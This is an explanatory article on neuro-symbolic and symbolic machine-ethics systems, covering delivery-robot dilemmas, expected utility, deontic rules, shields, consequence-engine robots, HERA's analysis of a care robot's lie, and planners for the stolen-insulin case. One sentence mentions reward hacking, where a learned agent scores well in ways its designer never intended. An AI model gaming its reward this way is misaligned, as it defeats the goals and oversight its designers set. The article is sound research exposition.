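# Neuro-symbolic systems that judge the ethical consequences of an agent's actions under uncertainty

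## Rules, predictions and two kinds of uncertainty

Machine ethics, a field between computer science and moral philosophy, studies how to build software and robots that act in morally acceptable ways. Some designs in the field, called neuro-symbolic systems, combine a learned model with a symbolic reasoner. The learned model, usually a neural network, is trained on data or experience, while the symbolic reasoner draws conclusions from explicit statements and rules that a person can read. People use the label "neuro-symbolic" for many different mixtures, as *Defining neurosymbolic AI* (2025) notes, but the stricter sense requires both neural learning and logical reasoning. In the systems covered here, the symbolic reasoner holds ethical rules and checks the actions of an agent (anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them) against those rules. Most of the evidence about such systems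 comes from games, grid worlds and text benchmarks, and some of the systems exist only as designs.

### A delivery robot at the kerb

A robot carrying groceries along a pavement might follow a simple traffic rule to stay out of the cycle lane. Suppose a child on a scooter comes round a corner, straight at it. If the robot brakes, the child may crash into it. If it moves into the cycle lane, the child has a clear path, but the robot has broken the rule and a cyclist may hit it. Injuries of this general sort have already led to litigation. Cortright (2026), in *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*, reported on a woman who accuses such a company of repeatedly striking and injuring her. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, discuss the same problem in cars, where a car speeds or mounts the pavement because breaking the rule carries less risk of harm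 than keeping it.

To turn a camera image into an action, the robot has to do four things. It must notice the morally relevant facts (there is a child, there is a cyclist twenty metres back, the green strip is a cycle lane), predict what each action would lead to, judge those results as harms or as breaches of rules, and choose an action. Many systems do only some of this. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 ethical machines, separates those that only judge an action from those that select or carry one out. *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners* (Upreti, Ciupa and Belle, 2025) distinguishes the facts of a situation, such as who is standing on which road, from the ethical aims that apply to it, such as minimising casualties. It proposes a framework but does not test it.

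The symbolic reasoner depends most on the learned model for noticing when a rule applies. A rule about people in danger has no effect until some component decides from raw input whether "person in danger" is currently true, a step called grounding. Designers often use neural networks for this step, since they can extract symbolic concepts directly from raw data (*Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Grounding can be wrong even when the system behaves correctly. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving system that must stop for red lights and pedestrians. Because both require the same response, the network may learn to represent pedestrians as red lights. The error starts to matter when someone reuses the network in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights but must still stop for people.

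### Rules alone, learning alone

An engineer could try to give all four jobs to one component by writing everything down as rules. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes in some detail the usual objection, which is that designers must decide in advance which rules to include, and the agent copes badly with whatever they did not anticipate. Tolmeijer and colleagues add that every exception means amending the rule, until it becomes extremely long. For example, "stay out of the cycle lane" becomes "stay out unless a person is in danger, and no cyclist is close, and the kerb is low enough to climb back".

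The opposite approach is to have a vehicle learn right behaviour from many examples. Reed and colleagues see three obstacles. Collisions are rare, so no training set will cover them all. The vehicle will not learn why a behaviour was right, so it has no principle to apply in a new situation. It also cannot justify its actions to a court or an injured person. This last objection is somewhat weaker now, since a current language model will produce a justification on request, but the justification need not describe the computation that led to the action. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, add that a single learned policy mixes pursuing a goal with the moral limits on that pursuit, so critics have no separate component to inspect or contest.

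Neuro-symbolic designs are meant to let each component make up for the other's weaknesses. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes symbolic methods as sound in their reasoning but brittle when information is incomplete, and learned methods as good with noisy data but hard to interpret. A combined system could also keep both weaknesses, with rules that still miss cases and learned perception that is still hard to interpret.

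### Predicting and choosing with numbers

The standard mathematical model of prediction and choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, the probability P(s, a, s′) that action a leads from state s to state s′, and a numerical reward R(s, a, s′) for each such transition. A policy π assigns an action to each state. An engineer can write the policy, a planner can compute it, or an agent can learn it from the rewards by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. The probabilities in the MDP represent outcome uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what result an action will have.

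Here is the kerb as an MDP, with invented numbers. An injury costs 10 and breaking the traffic rule costs 1.

| Action | Result | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | The child hits the robot and suffers an injury | 0.2 | −10 |
| Brake | No injury | 0.8 | 0 |
| Enter the cycle lane | A cyclist hits the robot and suffers an injury | 0.02 | −11 |
| Enter the cycle lane | No injury, robot now in the lane | 0.98 | −1 |

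The expected value of an action is the sum of each result's value times its probability. Braking has an expected value of 0.2 × (−10) = −2. Entering the lane has an expected value of 0.02 × (−11) + 0.98 × (−1) = −1.2, which is higher, so the robot should break the rule.

But the robot then has to get out of the lane again. Suppose that this carries a 10% chance of injuring a cyclist, so that being in the lane has a value of −1. The general formula for the value of a state under a policy takes such later steps into account:

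V(s) = the sum over s′ of P(s, π(s), s′) × [R(s, π(s), s′) + V(s′)]

The expected value of entering the lane is now 0.02 × (−11) + 0.98 × (−1 − 1) = −2.18, which is worse than braking. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) criticize most existing machine-ethics systems for calculating only the earlier sum and choosing the single action that looks best at that moment.

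This calculation treats breaking the traffic rule as a penalty that other outcomes can outweigh. If the penalty were halved, the lane would again have the best score, at −1.68. Many people would say that a prohibition is different in kind from such a penalty.

### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Deontic logic is the logic of statements about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. Write O(p) for "it is obligatory that p". In the traditional scheme, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out, the other two notions follow from this one:

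- Permission: P(p) = ¬O(¬p). Something is permitted if its opposite is not obligatory.
- Prohibition: F(p) = O(¬p). Something is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory.

If p stands for "the robot stays out of the cycle lane", the traffic rule is O(p), or equivalently F(¬p). O(p) does not imply p, so the logic can describe a robot that is currently breaking a rule.

A norm is an explicit statement that something is obligatory, permitted or forbidden in given circumstances. If the robot also has a norm to prevent injuries, and can prevent one only by using the cycle lane, then both O(p) and O(¬p) hold. This contradicts the principle in standard deontic logic that obligations never conflict, ¬(O(p) ∧ O(¬p)). In classical logic, any statement can be derived from a contradiction, including that the robot is permitted to run the child over.

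Designers can avoid this with a defeasible rule, which holds unless a stronger rule or an exception overrides it. In an example from *Autonomes Fahren*, a book on automated driving, the vehicle must obey traffic laws except where that would conflict with three higher-ranked rules, which would let it break the traffic code to protect human life. *Autonomes Fahren* also questions whether traffic laws are duties of this strict kind at all. The exception has no probability threshold, so designers can't tell from it how likely the child must be to crash into the robot before the exception applies.

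### Why maximise expected utility, and why not

Expected utility theory is the orthodox account of how an agent should choose under uncertainty. Each possible outcome has a utility, a number that reflects how much reason there is to bring it about, and the agent ought to take an option with the highest probability-weighted sum of utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with a doctor, Jill, whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it. Of drugs B and C, one is a perfect cure and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which. With utilities of +90 for relief, +100 for the cure and −100 for death, drug A has an expected utility of 90, while B and C have 0 each. Jill should therefore prescribe A, even though she is certain that it is not the best drug. The rule "Do whatever is most likely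 to be best" would have her prescribe B or C. There is also a formal argument for the theory. If the facts about which options are permissible satisfy a few plausible-looking conditions, then utilities can be assigned so that the permissible options are exactly those that maximise expected utility.

The basic objection to giving harms numerical values is that enough lesser harms add up to a greater one. If an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100, ten injuries are as bad as one death, which Kolker and colleagues say does not match intuition. Changing the value of a death to −10,000 only raises the number of equivalent injuries to 1,000. The original values also make a 10% chance of killing someone exactly as bad as one certain injury.

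The complaint about ten injuries is an objection to adding up harms, which expected utility theory does not require. Under the theory, the utility of ten injuries can be any number below the utility of one. But an ordinary MDP values a policy by summing the rewards along the way, so a system that scores each injury separately is open to the objection. The trade between a certain injury and a chance of death results from weighting outcomes by their probability. A defender can reply that people accept such trades whenever they drive a friend to the airport, at some small risk to pedestrians.

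The alternatives also have problems. A ban on any action that might break a moral rule would rule out driving to the airport. A more lenient rule would allow an action if its chance of killing an innocent person is below a threshold of, say, 0.1%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two standard worries about this approach, that any threshold looks arbitrary and that acceptable risks add up to unacceptable ones. The second seems especially awkward for robots, which repeat the same actions many times. A thousand manoeuvres, each with a 0.09% chance of causing a death, would all pass the test, but together they carry about a 59% chance of at least one death.

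A designer could instead rank deaths strictly above injuries, so that no number of injuries adds up to a death. Then even a tiny difference in the chance of a death outweighs any number of certain injuries. Or the designer could cap the value assigned to an action's benefits. If saving lives can never be worth more than 100 and killing an innocent person counts as −1,000, the agent will never take an action that is certain to kill an innocent person in order to save others, but it may accept up to a 10% risk of killing one if it saves enough people. This keeps something like a prohibition within the expected utility framework, but someone has to justify more numbers.

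### Disputed morals and other people's actions

These calculations assume that someone knows what is bad and how bad it is. Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that a vehicle should not swerve to avoid a person in its path unless it can do so without imposing risks on others. On that view, the robot should brake even if swerving into the cycle lane has the better expected value, because swerving shifts danger onto a cyclist. Better sensors would not settle this disagreement, which reflects moral uncertainty, or uncertainty about which moral theory or ranking of values is right. Moral uncertainty can remain even when every outcome is certain.

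One response is to follow whichever theory seems most probable. This ignores, for instance, a 49% chance that the action is an atrocity. Another is to take expectations a second time, across moral theories as well as outcomes, but then the theories need a common scale, and it is hard to say how many units of utilitarian loss equal one breach of an absolute duty. The formula that Upreti and colleagues propose has a similar shape:

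U(a) = the sum over i and j of P(cᵢ) × P(eⱼ | cᵢ) × u(a | cᵢ, eⱼ)

The c's are circumstances and the e's are ethical aims. The weights express each aim's priority in the circumstances and are not quite degrees of belief in a theory, but the sum still requires utilities from different principles to be on a common scale. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) avoids that requirement by comparing arguments about each choice, made from the standpoint of its possible outcomes.

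Uncertainty about what other agents will do differs from outcome uncertainty because their behaviour can change in response to the robot's policy. The table gave a 2% chance that a cyclist hits the robot, and an MDP can use that figure as long as cyclists keep their habits. But if robots start dropping into cycle lanes, cyclists may ride differently, which would change the 2%. Reed and colleagues stress that other road users need to be able to predict an automated vehicle. They cite a study by Goodall that found automated vehicles 4.8 times more likely than human-driven ones to be hit from behind. Goodall suspects that the automated vehicles' choices about where and when to stop at junctions contributed. Some planners handle uncertainty about other agents without probabilities. Kolker and colleagues mention work by Grandi and others in which an agent assumes the best about the others, assumes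 the worst, or acts to avoid blame.

### Where rules can enter

A designer who has settled on some rules still has to put them somewhere, and the place affects how firmly they hold.

A rule applied during training usually becomes a penalty in the reward. Marra and colleagues describe this as encouraging compliance rather than enforcing it. The learned model can still break the rule if it gains enough reward elsewhere, and nothing guarantees its behaviour on new inputs. It may also score well in ways the designer never wanted, which is called reward hacking. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) separates the reward, which defines the agent's mission, from the norms, which are logical constraints on how the agent pursues it.

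Penalties also raise the adding-up problem again across episodes (an episode is one run from start to finish). An agent that breaks a rule once in every episode has the same average number of violations as one that breaks it ten times in every tenth episode and never in the others. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, tested this in Craftax, a survival game where killing harmless animals or felling too many trees earns extra points. They compared four methods: fixed penalties, a weighted sum of game reward and penalty, a limit on the average number of violations, and an objective that scores each episode on its own totals. The four were indistinguishable when plotted as average return against average violations, but they differed in their worst tenth of episodes. With one violation allowed per episode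 and equal average returns, agents with the per-episode objective averaged 1.04 violations in those worst episodes, compared with 1.14 for agents with the limit on the average and 2.20 for agents with the weighted sum. Three training runs per setting in one game is modest evidence, and even the best method does not guarantee an episode without violations, but the result is a good reason to distrust ethical scores based only on averages.

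A system can instead apply rules during planning, when it compares whole courses of action before it moves. Kolker and colleagues describe one such framework, the Ethically Compliant Autonomous System, which looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy a moral principle, though sometimes no policy does. This kind of planning also needs transition probabilities, which somebody would have to estimate for a real pavement.

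A third place is between the agent's choice and the world. A shield is a layer that removes an agent's rule-breaking actions or, in probabilistic versions, makes them less likely. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) distinguishes pre-shields, which delete forbidden actions before the agent chooses, from post-shields, which let the agent choose and replace an unsafe choice with a safe default. The default needs as much thought as the rule, because the obvious one for the delivery robot is braking, which in the table injures the child one time in five. A normative supervisor is similar to a shield. It is a symbolic reasoner that tells a learning agent which actions comply with a set of norms. Such filters can enforce a rule, whereas a penalty only discourages breaking it, though Marra and colleagues add that the guarantee rests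 on assumptions about perception and the environment. If the camera misses the child, for example, the child's presence won't trigger the shield. Singh and colleagues also note that shielding makes the system around the agent safe rather than the agent itself, so an agent that has behaved well only behind a shield may not behave well without one.

Finally, rules can check judgements instead of actions. A learned model reads a description of an act and gives a verdict, such as "acceptable". A symbolic reasoner then compares the verdict with explicit rules and corrects it if it conflicts with them. Such a system judges acts but doesn't choose them, so it prevents harm only if a person or another program acts on the corrected verdict.

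## Early robots that predicted an action's effects before choosing

In the 2010s, several research groups built programs that predicted an action's effects and then applied an ethical rule to them. People wrote both the rules and the world model that produced the predictions. Because the programs had little or no learned part, they are precursors of neuro-symbolic systems rather than examples of them. Some ran on physical robots in a laboratory, and others only solved textbook dilemmas.

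### The consequence engine

Suppose a robot and a person are both heading for a hole in the ground, and only the robot has detected it. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, used this scene to explain their consequence engine, a simulator that tries out a robot's possible actions before the robot takes one. It runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller and works in four steps:

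1. It reads in the current position and heading of the robot and of anyone nearby.
2. It simulates the robot carrying out one candidate action while the others carry on as they are.
3. It scores the danger to each of them, with 0 for safe, 4 for a slow collision and 10 for falling into the hole.
4. After repeating this for every candidate, it applies an ethical rule to the scores and passes the ranked actions to the controller.

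| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Turn right, into the person's path | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

Under this rule, if the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that leaves the person least unsafe. Here that means turning right and bumping into her, whereas a robot that was only forbidden to collide with people could stand still while she fell.

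The engine predicts a single future for each action, in which the other party continues in a straight line at the same speed. It assigns no probability to that future, so it cannot distinguish a 2% risk of collision from a 20% risk.

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on small wheeled robots called e-pucks, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. A second e-puck stood in for the person. It could not detect the hole and drove straight towards it, but it would swerve to avoid a collision, so the first robot could rescue it by getting in its way. Every half second the engine simulated about 30 actions, each up to ten seconds ahead. To rank that many actions, the programmers added up scores for each one, with one term favouring moves towards the robot's goal and a stronger term favouring moves towards anyone in danger.

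The robot avoided the hole in every run when it was alone in the arena. When one other robot was in danger, it rescued that robot in every run. The researchers then sent two robots towards the hole at once, from equal distances. In 33 of these runs, the first robot rescued one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times.

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, 2014), a blog post about the same experiments, explains the 14 failures. The robot had time to save one of the two, but it would start towards one, turn to the other and arrive too late for both. The engine chooses again every half second, with no memory of its last choice. This helps when a prediction is slightly off, because the error shrinks as the robot gets closer, but it also lets the robot abandon a rescue it has begun. Many of the successes were luck, since small differences in starting time and position made one danger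 show up first.

The researchers deliberately left out a tie-breaking rule, partly because they thought ethicists should choose it. That is a fair reason not to rank one person above another. But the robot could have tossed a coin and stuck with the result. This would have favoured nobody and would probably have saved at least one robot in most of those 14 runs.

### What model checking could prove

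A few dozen runs cannot cover every situation a robot might meet. Formal verification uses logic to establish that a program has a stated property. One method, model checking, explores every possible execution of a program or a model of it. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) applied model checking to a consequence engine they had rewritten for the purpose. The new version kept the actions that did least harm to humans and, among those, the ones that did least harm to the robot. The earlier version had combined progress towards the goal and the danger to each party in a single score.

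Model checking needs a finite number of states, so they replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. The robot could reach any square in one move, and at each step each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. They proved that the robot always reached its goal, but could not prove that the humans never fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a human. They did prove that a human did not fall if the robot had registered that the human was in danger and that it had a safe path to that human.

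They also calculated each human's probability of falling into the hole. The first human never fell in, while the second did with a probability of 0.71875. The results differed because the set-up had the robot always begin by moving to the same far corner, which left the hole between it and the second human. Both figures are very different from those for the physical robots, mainly because the grid was crude, according to Dennis and colleagues.

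They then checked the engine without a grid, using four abstract actions. Each action could have any combination of four predicted outcomes (human in hole, robot in hole, human in collision, robot in collision), which gives 65,536 cases. They proved that if the engine selects an action predicted to put a human in the hole, then every other action was predicted to do the same. The proof covers only how the engine ranks actions, so it holds for any set of predictions, including wrong ones.

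A later project brought the proof closer to the software on the robot. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues used two humanoid NAO robots, one of them again standing in for a person. Their engine compared possible tasks using explicit priorities based on Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, with human safety first, then obedience, then the robot's own safety. In one demonstration, the robot was ordered to walk to a dangerous object. It first intercepted the other robot, which was walking towards the same object, and then obeyed.

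Bremner and colleagues automatically translated the decision code into a form that a model checker could read. With two tasks to choose between, each proof took under a minute. With three, they gave up after a week. They completed the three-task proofs, in 64 to 76 hours each, only after adding assumptions about the inputs, such as that if task 1 is safer than task 2 and task 2 is safer than task 3, then task 1 is safer than task 3. The robot in the rescue demonstration compared five tasks. The researchers accept that no such proof can show that a robot in an unpredictable world always does the right thing, but they think it can show that the robot acts for the right reasons.

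### HERA: one situation, several moral principles

Asimov's order is a single moral code, fixed in advance. In *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel describe HERA (hybrid ethical reasoning agents), a software library that keeps the description of a situation separate from the moral principle, so that several principles can judge the same case. The description, called a causal agency model, represents the available actions and their possible consequences as variables that are either true or false. An equation for each consequence specifies which actions or other consequences bring it about, and the graph of these dependencies has no loops. The model also gives each action and consequence a utility and records which consequences the agent intends.

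One of their examples is a care robot that wants an elderly man, Mr. Smith, to exercise. It can tell him, falsely, that it will go to the junkyard if he doesn't. The causal chain is:

lie → false belief → motivation → exercise → health

The false belief has a utility of −1, health has +5 and ill health has −5. The robot intends only the health.

HERA represents a moral principle as a logical formula and checks whether the formula is true of the model. The utilitarian principle permits an action if no alternative has a higher total utility. Lying has a total utility of −1 + 5 = 4 and not lying has −5, so the principle permits only lying.

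The principle of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology, allows harm as a side effect of a good action but not as a means to it. HERA splits it into five conditions:

| Condition | The lie to Mr. Smith | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The act itself is good or neutral | Utility of lying is 0 | Yes |
| The agent intends no bad consequence | It does not intend the false belief | Yes |
| The agent intends some good consequence | It intends his health | Yes |
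| No bad consequence is a means to a good one | The false belief leads to his health | No |
| The consequences are good on balance | −1 + 5 = 4 | Yes |

HERA tests the fourth condition by setting "false belief" to false and recalculating the equations. Mr. Smith is then not motivated, does not exercise and is not healthy. His health therefore depended on the deception, so the principle forbids the lie. Because HERA records which condition failed, the project's robot, IMMANUEL, can give that condition as its reason.

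This "but-for" test of causation can give odd results. In another example, an overloaded boat will sink and drown everyone unless the crew throw the biggest person overboard. HERA's version of double effect permits this. The person would have drowned anyway, so by the but-for test, throwing him overboard does not cause his death. Most people would say it plainly does, even if they thought the act was justified.

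Developers can also misjudge how a model they wrote will behave, even when it is readable. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a smart home that used the principle of double effect. During a fire in the dark, people could leave only if the lights were on. The developers had assigned a utility of −1 to having the lights on, because of the electricity used, and +10 to people's safety. The system refused to evacuate the house because having the lights on was both a bad consequence and a means of escape, and the principle's fourth condition forbids bad means however small the harm. The developers could not at first agree on a remedy. They now lean towards modelling electricity use as a separate consequence of the lights being on, which would make the harm a side effect.

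The smart home's reasoner applied its principle correctly, so proving that it did so would not have exposed the mistake. Dennis and Fisher conclude that designers should also check specific scenarios, such as whether the system always evacuates in a fire. They doubt that approval by the people affected is enough, since many would have missed the problem too.

The utilities may need to change with the circumstances. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues built this into JUNO, a system that combines HERA with a model checker. In one example, poor visibility lowers utility by 10 during the day and evening but has no effect on it at night, when people are asleep.

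### Learning what people value

HERA treats moral uncertainty as uncertainty about utilities. The robot holds several causal agency models, each with a probability, and updates the probabilities when it observes people praising or condemning something. Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately silly problem in which the robot does not know whether it should bake people a cake or kill three of them. The four models are that both are bad, only cake is good, only death is good, or both are good, and each starts with a probability of 0.25. The robot assumes that people praise a good thing with probability 0.8 and anything else with probability 0.2, and that they condemn bad things and anything else with the same respective probabilities.

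| | Both bad | Only cake good | Only death good | Both good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After someone praises a cake | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| After someone condemns a death | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

HERA calculates the probability that a principle permits an action by adding up the probabilities of the models in which it does. Under utilitarianism, the probability that baking is permitted starts at 0.5 and doesn't change after the praise, because baking a good cake is still wrong if killing is even better. It rises to 0.8 once someone condemns a death. Double effect does not compare baking with killing, so the praise alone raises the probability to 0.8.

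At the end, killing still has a 0.2 probability of being permissible under each principle. HERA has no rule for how low that probability must be before the robot may ignore it, or how high before the robot may act. It also doesn't assign probabilities to the principles themselves. Lindner and colleagues suggest that when the principles conflict, the robot could hesitate or ask people what they think.

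### Trolley cases with probabilities

In HERA's equations an action's effects are certain, so the lie always makes Mr. Smith healthy. Han, Saptawijaya and Pereira had already dropped that assumption in an earlier system, described in *Moral Reasoning Under Uncertainty*. They wrote trolley problems as logic programs, which are lists of facts and rules from which a computer derives conclusions. They combined P-log, a language that can attach probabilities to facts, with a program that generates and ranks the possible decisions. They present the system as a proof of principle rather than an ethics for machines.

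In the first case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Each of the five has a 0.6 probability of being helped off the track by the others. Anyone who gets no help dies, and anyone who gets help still dies with probability 0.4. Each person's chance of dying is therefore 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, and the chance that all five die is 0.64⁵, or about 0.107. The program multiplies this by five, gets about 0.54 and compares it with the one certain death on the side track. Since 0.54 is less than 1, it recommends doing nothing. If people who get help die with probability 0.6 instead, the chance that all five die rises to 0.254, the product exceeds 1, and the program recommends throwing the switch.

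The calculation leaves out every outcome in which one, two, three or four people die. The expected number of deaths from doing nothing is 5 × 0.64 = 3.2, more than three times the toll on the side track. Even perfectly effective help could not justify doing nothing by this measure, because 40% of the people get no help and die, which already makes two expected deaths. The program responds to probabilities, as its designers intended, but its advice in the first version depends on a shortcut in the code.

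Their second case is a variant of the footbridge problem. A man named Ian can shove someone off a bridge in the hope that he lands near a switch, survives and diverts the trolley. The program now compares expected utilities, taking into account the risk that the victim later takes revenge on Ian. Raising the chance of revenge from 1% to 20% changes the recommendation from shoving to watching. But the designers had counted revenge as a loss of 10 and five deaths as a loss of 5. Han and colleagues observe that Ian's safety can outweigh everything else in this model, and that double effect forbids the shove even when it has the higher expected utility.

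The same method applies to an act that nobody saw. A jury knows that a man died on the track and that Ian was on the bridge. The program returns "guilty" if the probability of an intentional shove is above 0.95 and "not guilty" if it is below 0.6. The probability is 0.05 if Ian was running and the bridge was slippery, and 0.97 if neither was true. If the jury knows only that the bridge was dry, the probability is about 0.8 and the program gives no verdict, which Han and colleagues interpret as a need for more evidence.

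### What the designers had to supply

Han and colleagues entered every probability and every cost by hand. Lindner and colleagues say HERA is limited by its need for hand-built causal models, and they hope robots will one day acquire these models from observation or conversation. These systems also judged one action at a time, though *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) extended such ethical principles to whole plans.

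The physical robots depended on their designers just as much. Winfield and colleagues programmed the layout of the arena, including the hole, into their robot's simulator, so the robot could not have responded if the hole had moved. It got every robot's position from an external tracking system rather than from its own sensors. Bremner and colleagues' robot inferred where the other robot was going by extending a line in that robot's direction of travel and picking the nearest object. The arena contained two objects, and the designers had already labelled one of them dangerous.

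## The stolen insulin: planning when outcomes and moral theories are both uncertain

Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and may die before his next delivery. His neighbour Carla keeps some at home for her own use, but he doesn't have permission to enter her house and take it. The philosopher Jules Coleman discussed this dilemma in the 1990s, and machine ethics researchers have since borrowed it. Hal faces outcome uncertainty, because the theft might save him or kill Carla. He also faces moral uncertainty if he doesn't know how much a rule against stealing matters compared with the lives at stake.

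The planner that Kolker and colleagues published in 2025 handles uncertainty about both outcomes and moral theories. It is entirely symbolic, with no learned model, and they tested it only on versions of Hal's problem.

### Looking back from each outcome

The planner builds on a procedure from moral philosophy. Hansson (2007), in *Hypothetical Retrospection*, proposes that before making a risky choice, a person should imagine each way it could turn out and ask, from that later standpoint, whether the choice was morally acceptable. The judgement must use the information and values the person has when choosing. Someone who turns down shares in a risky company may regret it when the company booms, but she can still think she chose correctly given what she knew.

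She may also defend her decision in one outcome by appealing to the others that could have happened. Suppose a factory owner puts an expensive fire alarm in a temporary building and it never goes off. He can defend the purchase because there might have been a fire. If there is a fire, he may wish he had bought sprinklers, but he can defend not buying them because a fire was unlikely and their cost would have ruled out other investments.

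Kolker and colleagues explain the procedure with another of Hansson's examples, a choice between an apple and a coin toss for a free holiday in Hawaii. Someone who loses the toss gets nothing, but can defend the choice by saying that an even chance of the holiday was worth far more than an apple. Someone who takes the apple has no such defence for passing up the toss. The toss is therefore the right choice, and we can conclude this without deciding how many apples a holiday is worth.

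Hansson objects to expected utility because people stop defending it once something goes wrong. After an accident, a company rarely says that the accident was an acceptable part of maximising total utility. It admits that it should have done more, or it blames someone else. This evidence is weaker than Hansson suggests, since a company could have a sound defence and still find it too embarrassing to use.

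A more basic objection is that the imagined journey adds nothing, because the person returns with the same information and values. Hansson replies that hindsight makes people take bad outcomes more seriously. That may be true of people, but it gives no reason to program a computer this way, so the case for the machine version has to rest on how it compares options.

Sometimes no option is acceptable from every standpoint. Hansson's advice is then to find, for each option, the outcome in which it would be hardest to defend, and to choose the option whose hardest case is least bad:

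choose a to minimise the maximum over v of f(a, v)

Here f(a, v) is the degree to which option a violates moral requirements from standpoint v. Probabilities can affect that degree, but the procedure doesn't require exact ones.

### Arguments and attacks

The first machine version, from 2023, chose between single actions. For every action and every outcome it might have, Kolker and colleagues generate an argument of the form "it was acceptable to do this, which led to that outcome with probability p". They then look for attacks, a technical term for one argument undermining another. An argument for action A attacks an argument for action B if the answer to both of these critical questions is yes:

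1. Did B's outcome violate a moral theory that A's outcome did not?
2. Was B more likely than A to violate that theory?

For utilitarianism, the questions become whether A's outcome had the higher utility and whether A had the higher expected utility. The second question expresses Hansson's condition "given what I then knew". If B turned out badly but had the higher expected utility, the argument for B is not defeated.

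They tried this on an invented library system. A student searches for material the night before an exam, and the software can use other students' borrowing records to identify a book that would help. Recommending it raises the chance of a pass from 0.3 to 0.54. If passing is all that counts, the program recommends the book. Kolker and colleagues then added a rule against misusing personal data. Every outcome of recommending the book breaks that rule, so every argument for recommending it is attacked, even where the student passes. The arguments for making no recommendation are attacked only where the student fails, which has a probability of 0.7. The program therefore makes no recommendation.

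### Waiting or stealing

The 2025 version compares whole policies. In the simplest form of Hal's problem, his delivery arrives in two hours, and he has a 0.6 chance of dying in each hour he waits. Each death counts as −10.

| Policy | Result | Probability | Utility | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Hal survives both hours | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0 | No |
| Wait | Hal dies in the second hour | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | −10 | No |
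| Wait | Hal dies in the first hour | 0.6 | −10 | No |
| Steal | Both live | 0.6 | 0 | Yes |
| Steal | Hal dies, as the insulin is not enough | 0.15 | −10 | Yes |
| Steal | Carla dies without her insulin | 0.15 | −10 | Yes |
| Steal | Both die | 0.1 | −20 | Yes |

Waiting has an expected utility of 0.84 × (−10) = −8.4. Stealing has 0.15 × (−10) + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−20) = −5.

Suppose Hal takes utilitarianism and an absolute ban on stealing equally seriously. The second theory forbids any action that carries any chance of theft.

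- On the utilitarian theory, stealing has the better expected utility, so only arguments for stealing can attack. The outcome in which both live has a higher utility than either outcome in which Hal waits and dies, so it attacks both of those. It can't attack the outcome in which Hal waits and survives, because the utilities are equal.
- On the ban, only arguments for waiting can attack. All three attack all four outcomes of stealing.

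Kolker and colleagues score each policy by its non-acceptability, N. Their diagram of the attacks adds up the probabilities of the outcomes under attack:

N(wait) = 0.24 + 0.6 = 0.84

N(steal) = 0.6 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.1 = 1.0

The lower score is better, so Hal should wait, which gives him an 84% chance of dying. A third policy, waiting an hour and stealing if he is still alive, does no better than stealing at once.

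Their formula does not match the diagram, because it multiplies each outcome's probability by the number of attacks on it. Waiting still scores 0.84, because each of its bad outcomes has one attacker, but stealing scores 3 × 1.0 = 3.0. Waiting is still the better choice here, but the formula, unlike the diagram's method, makes the result depend on how finely the programmer divides the outcomes. If someone split "both live" into four versions according to the weather, each outcome in which Hal dies would have four attackers, and waiting would score 3.36. The formula would then favor stealing, although nothing morally important has changed.

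Stakeholders who think one theory matters more can rank it higher. If a higher-ranked theory favours a policy, it blocks attacks on that policy from lower-ranked theories. With utilitarianism ranked first, the ban can no longer count against stealing, and stealing scores 0 while waiting scores 0.84. With the ban ranked first, waiting scores 0 and stealing scores 1.0. Theories can also tie in rank, which represents either moral uncertainty or indifference.

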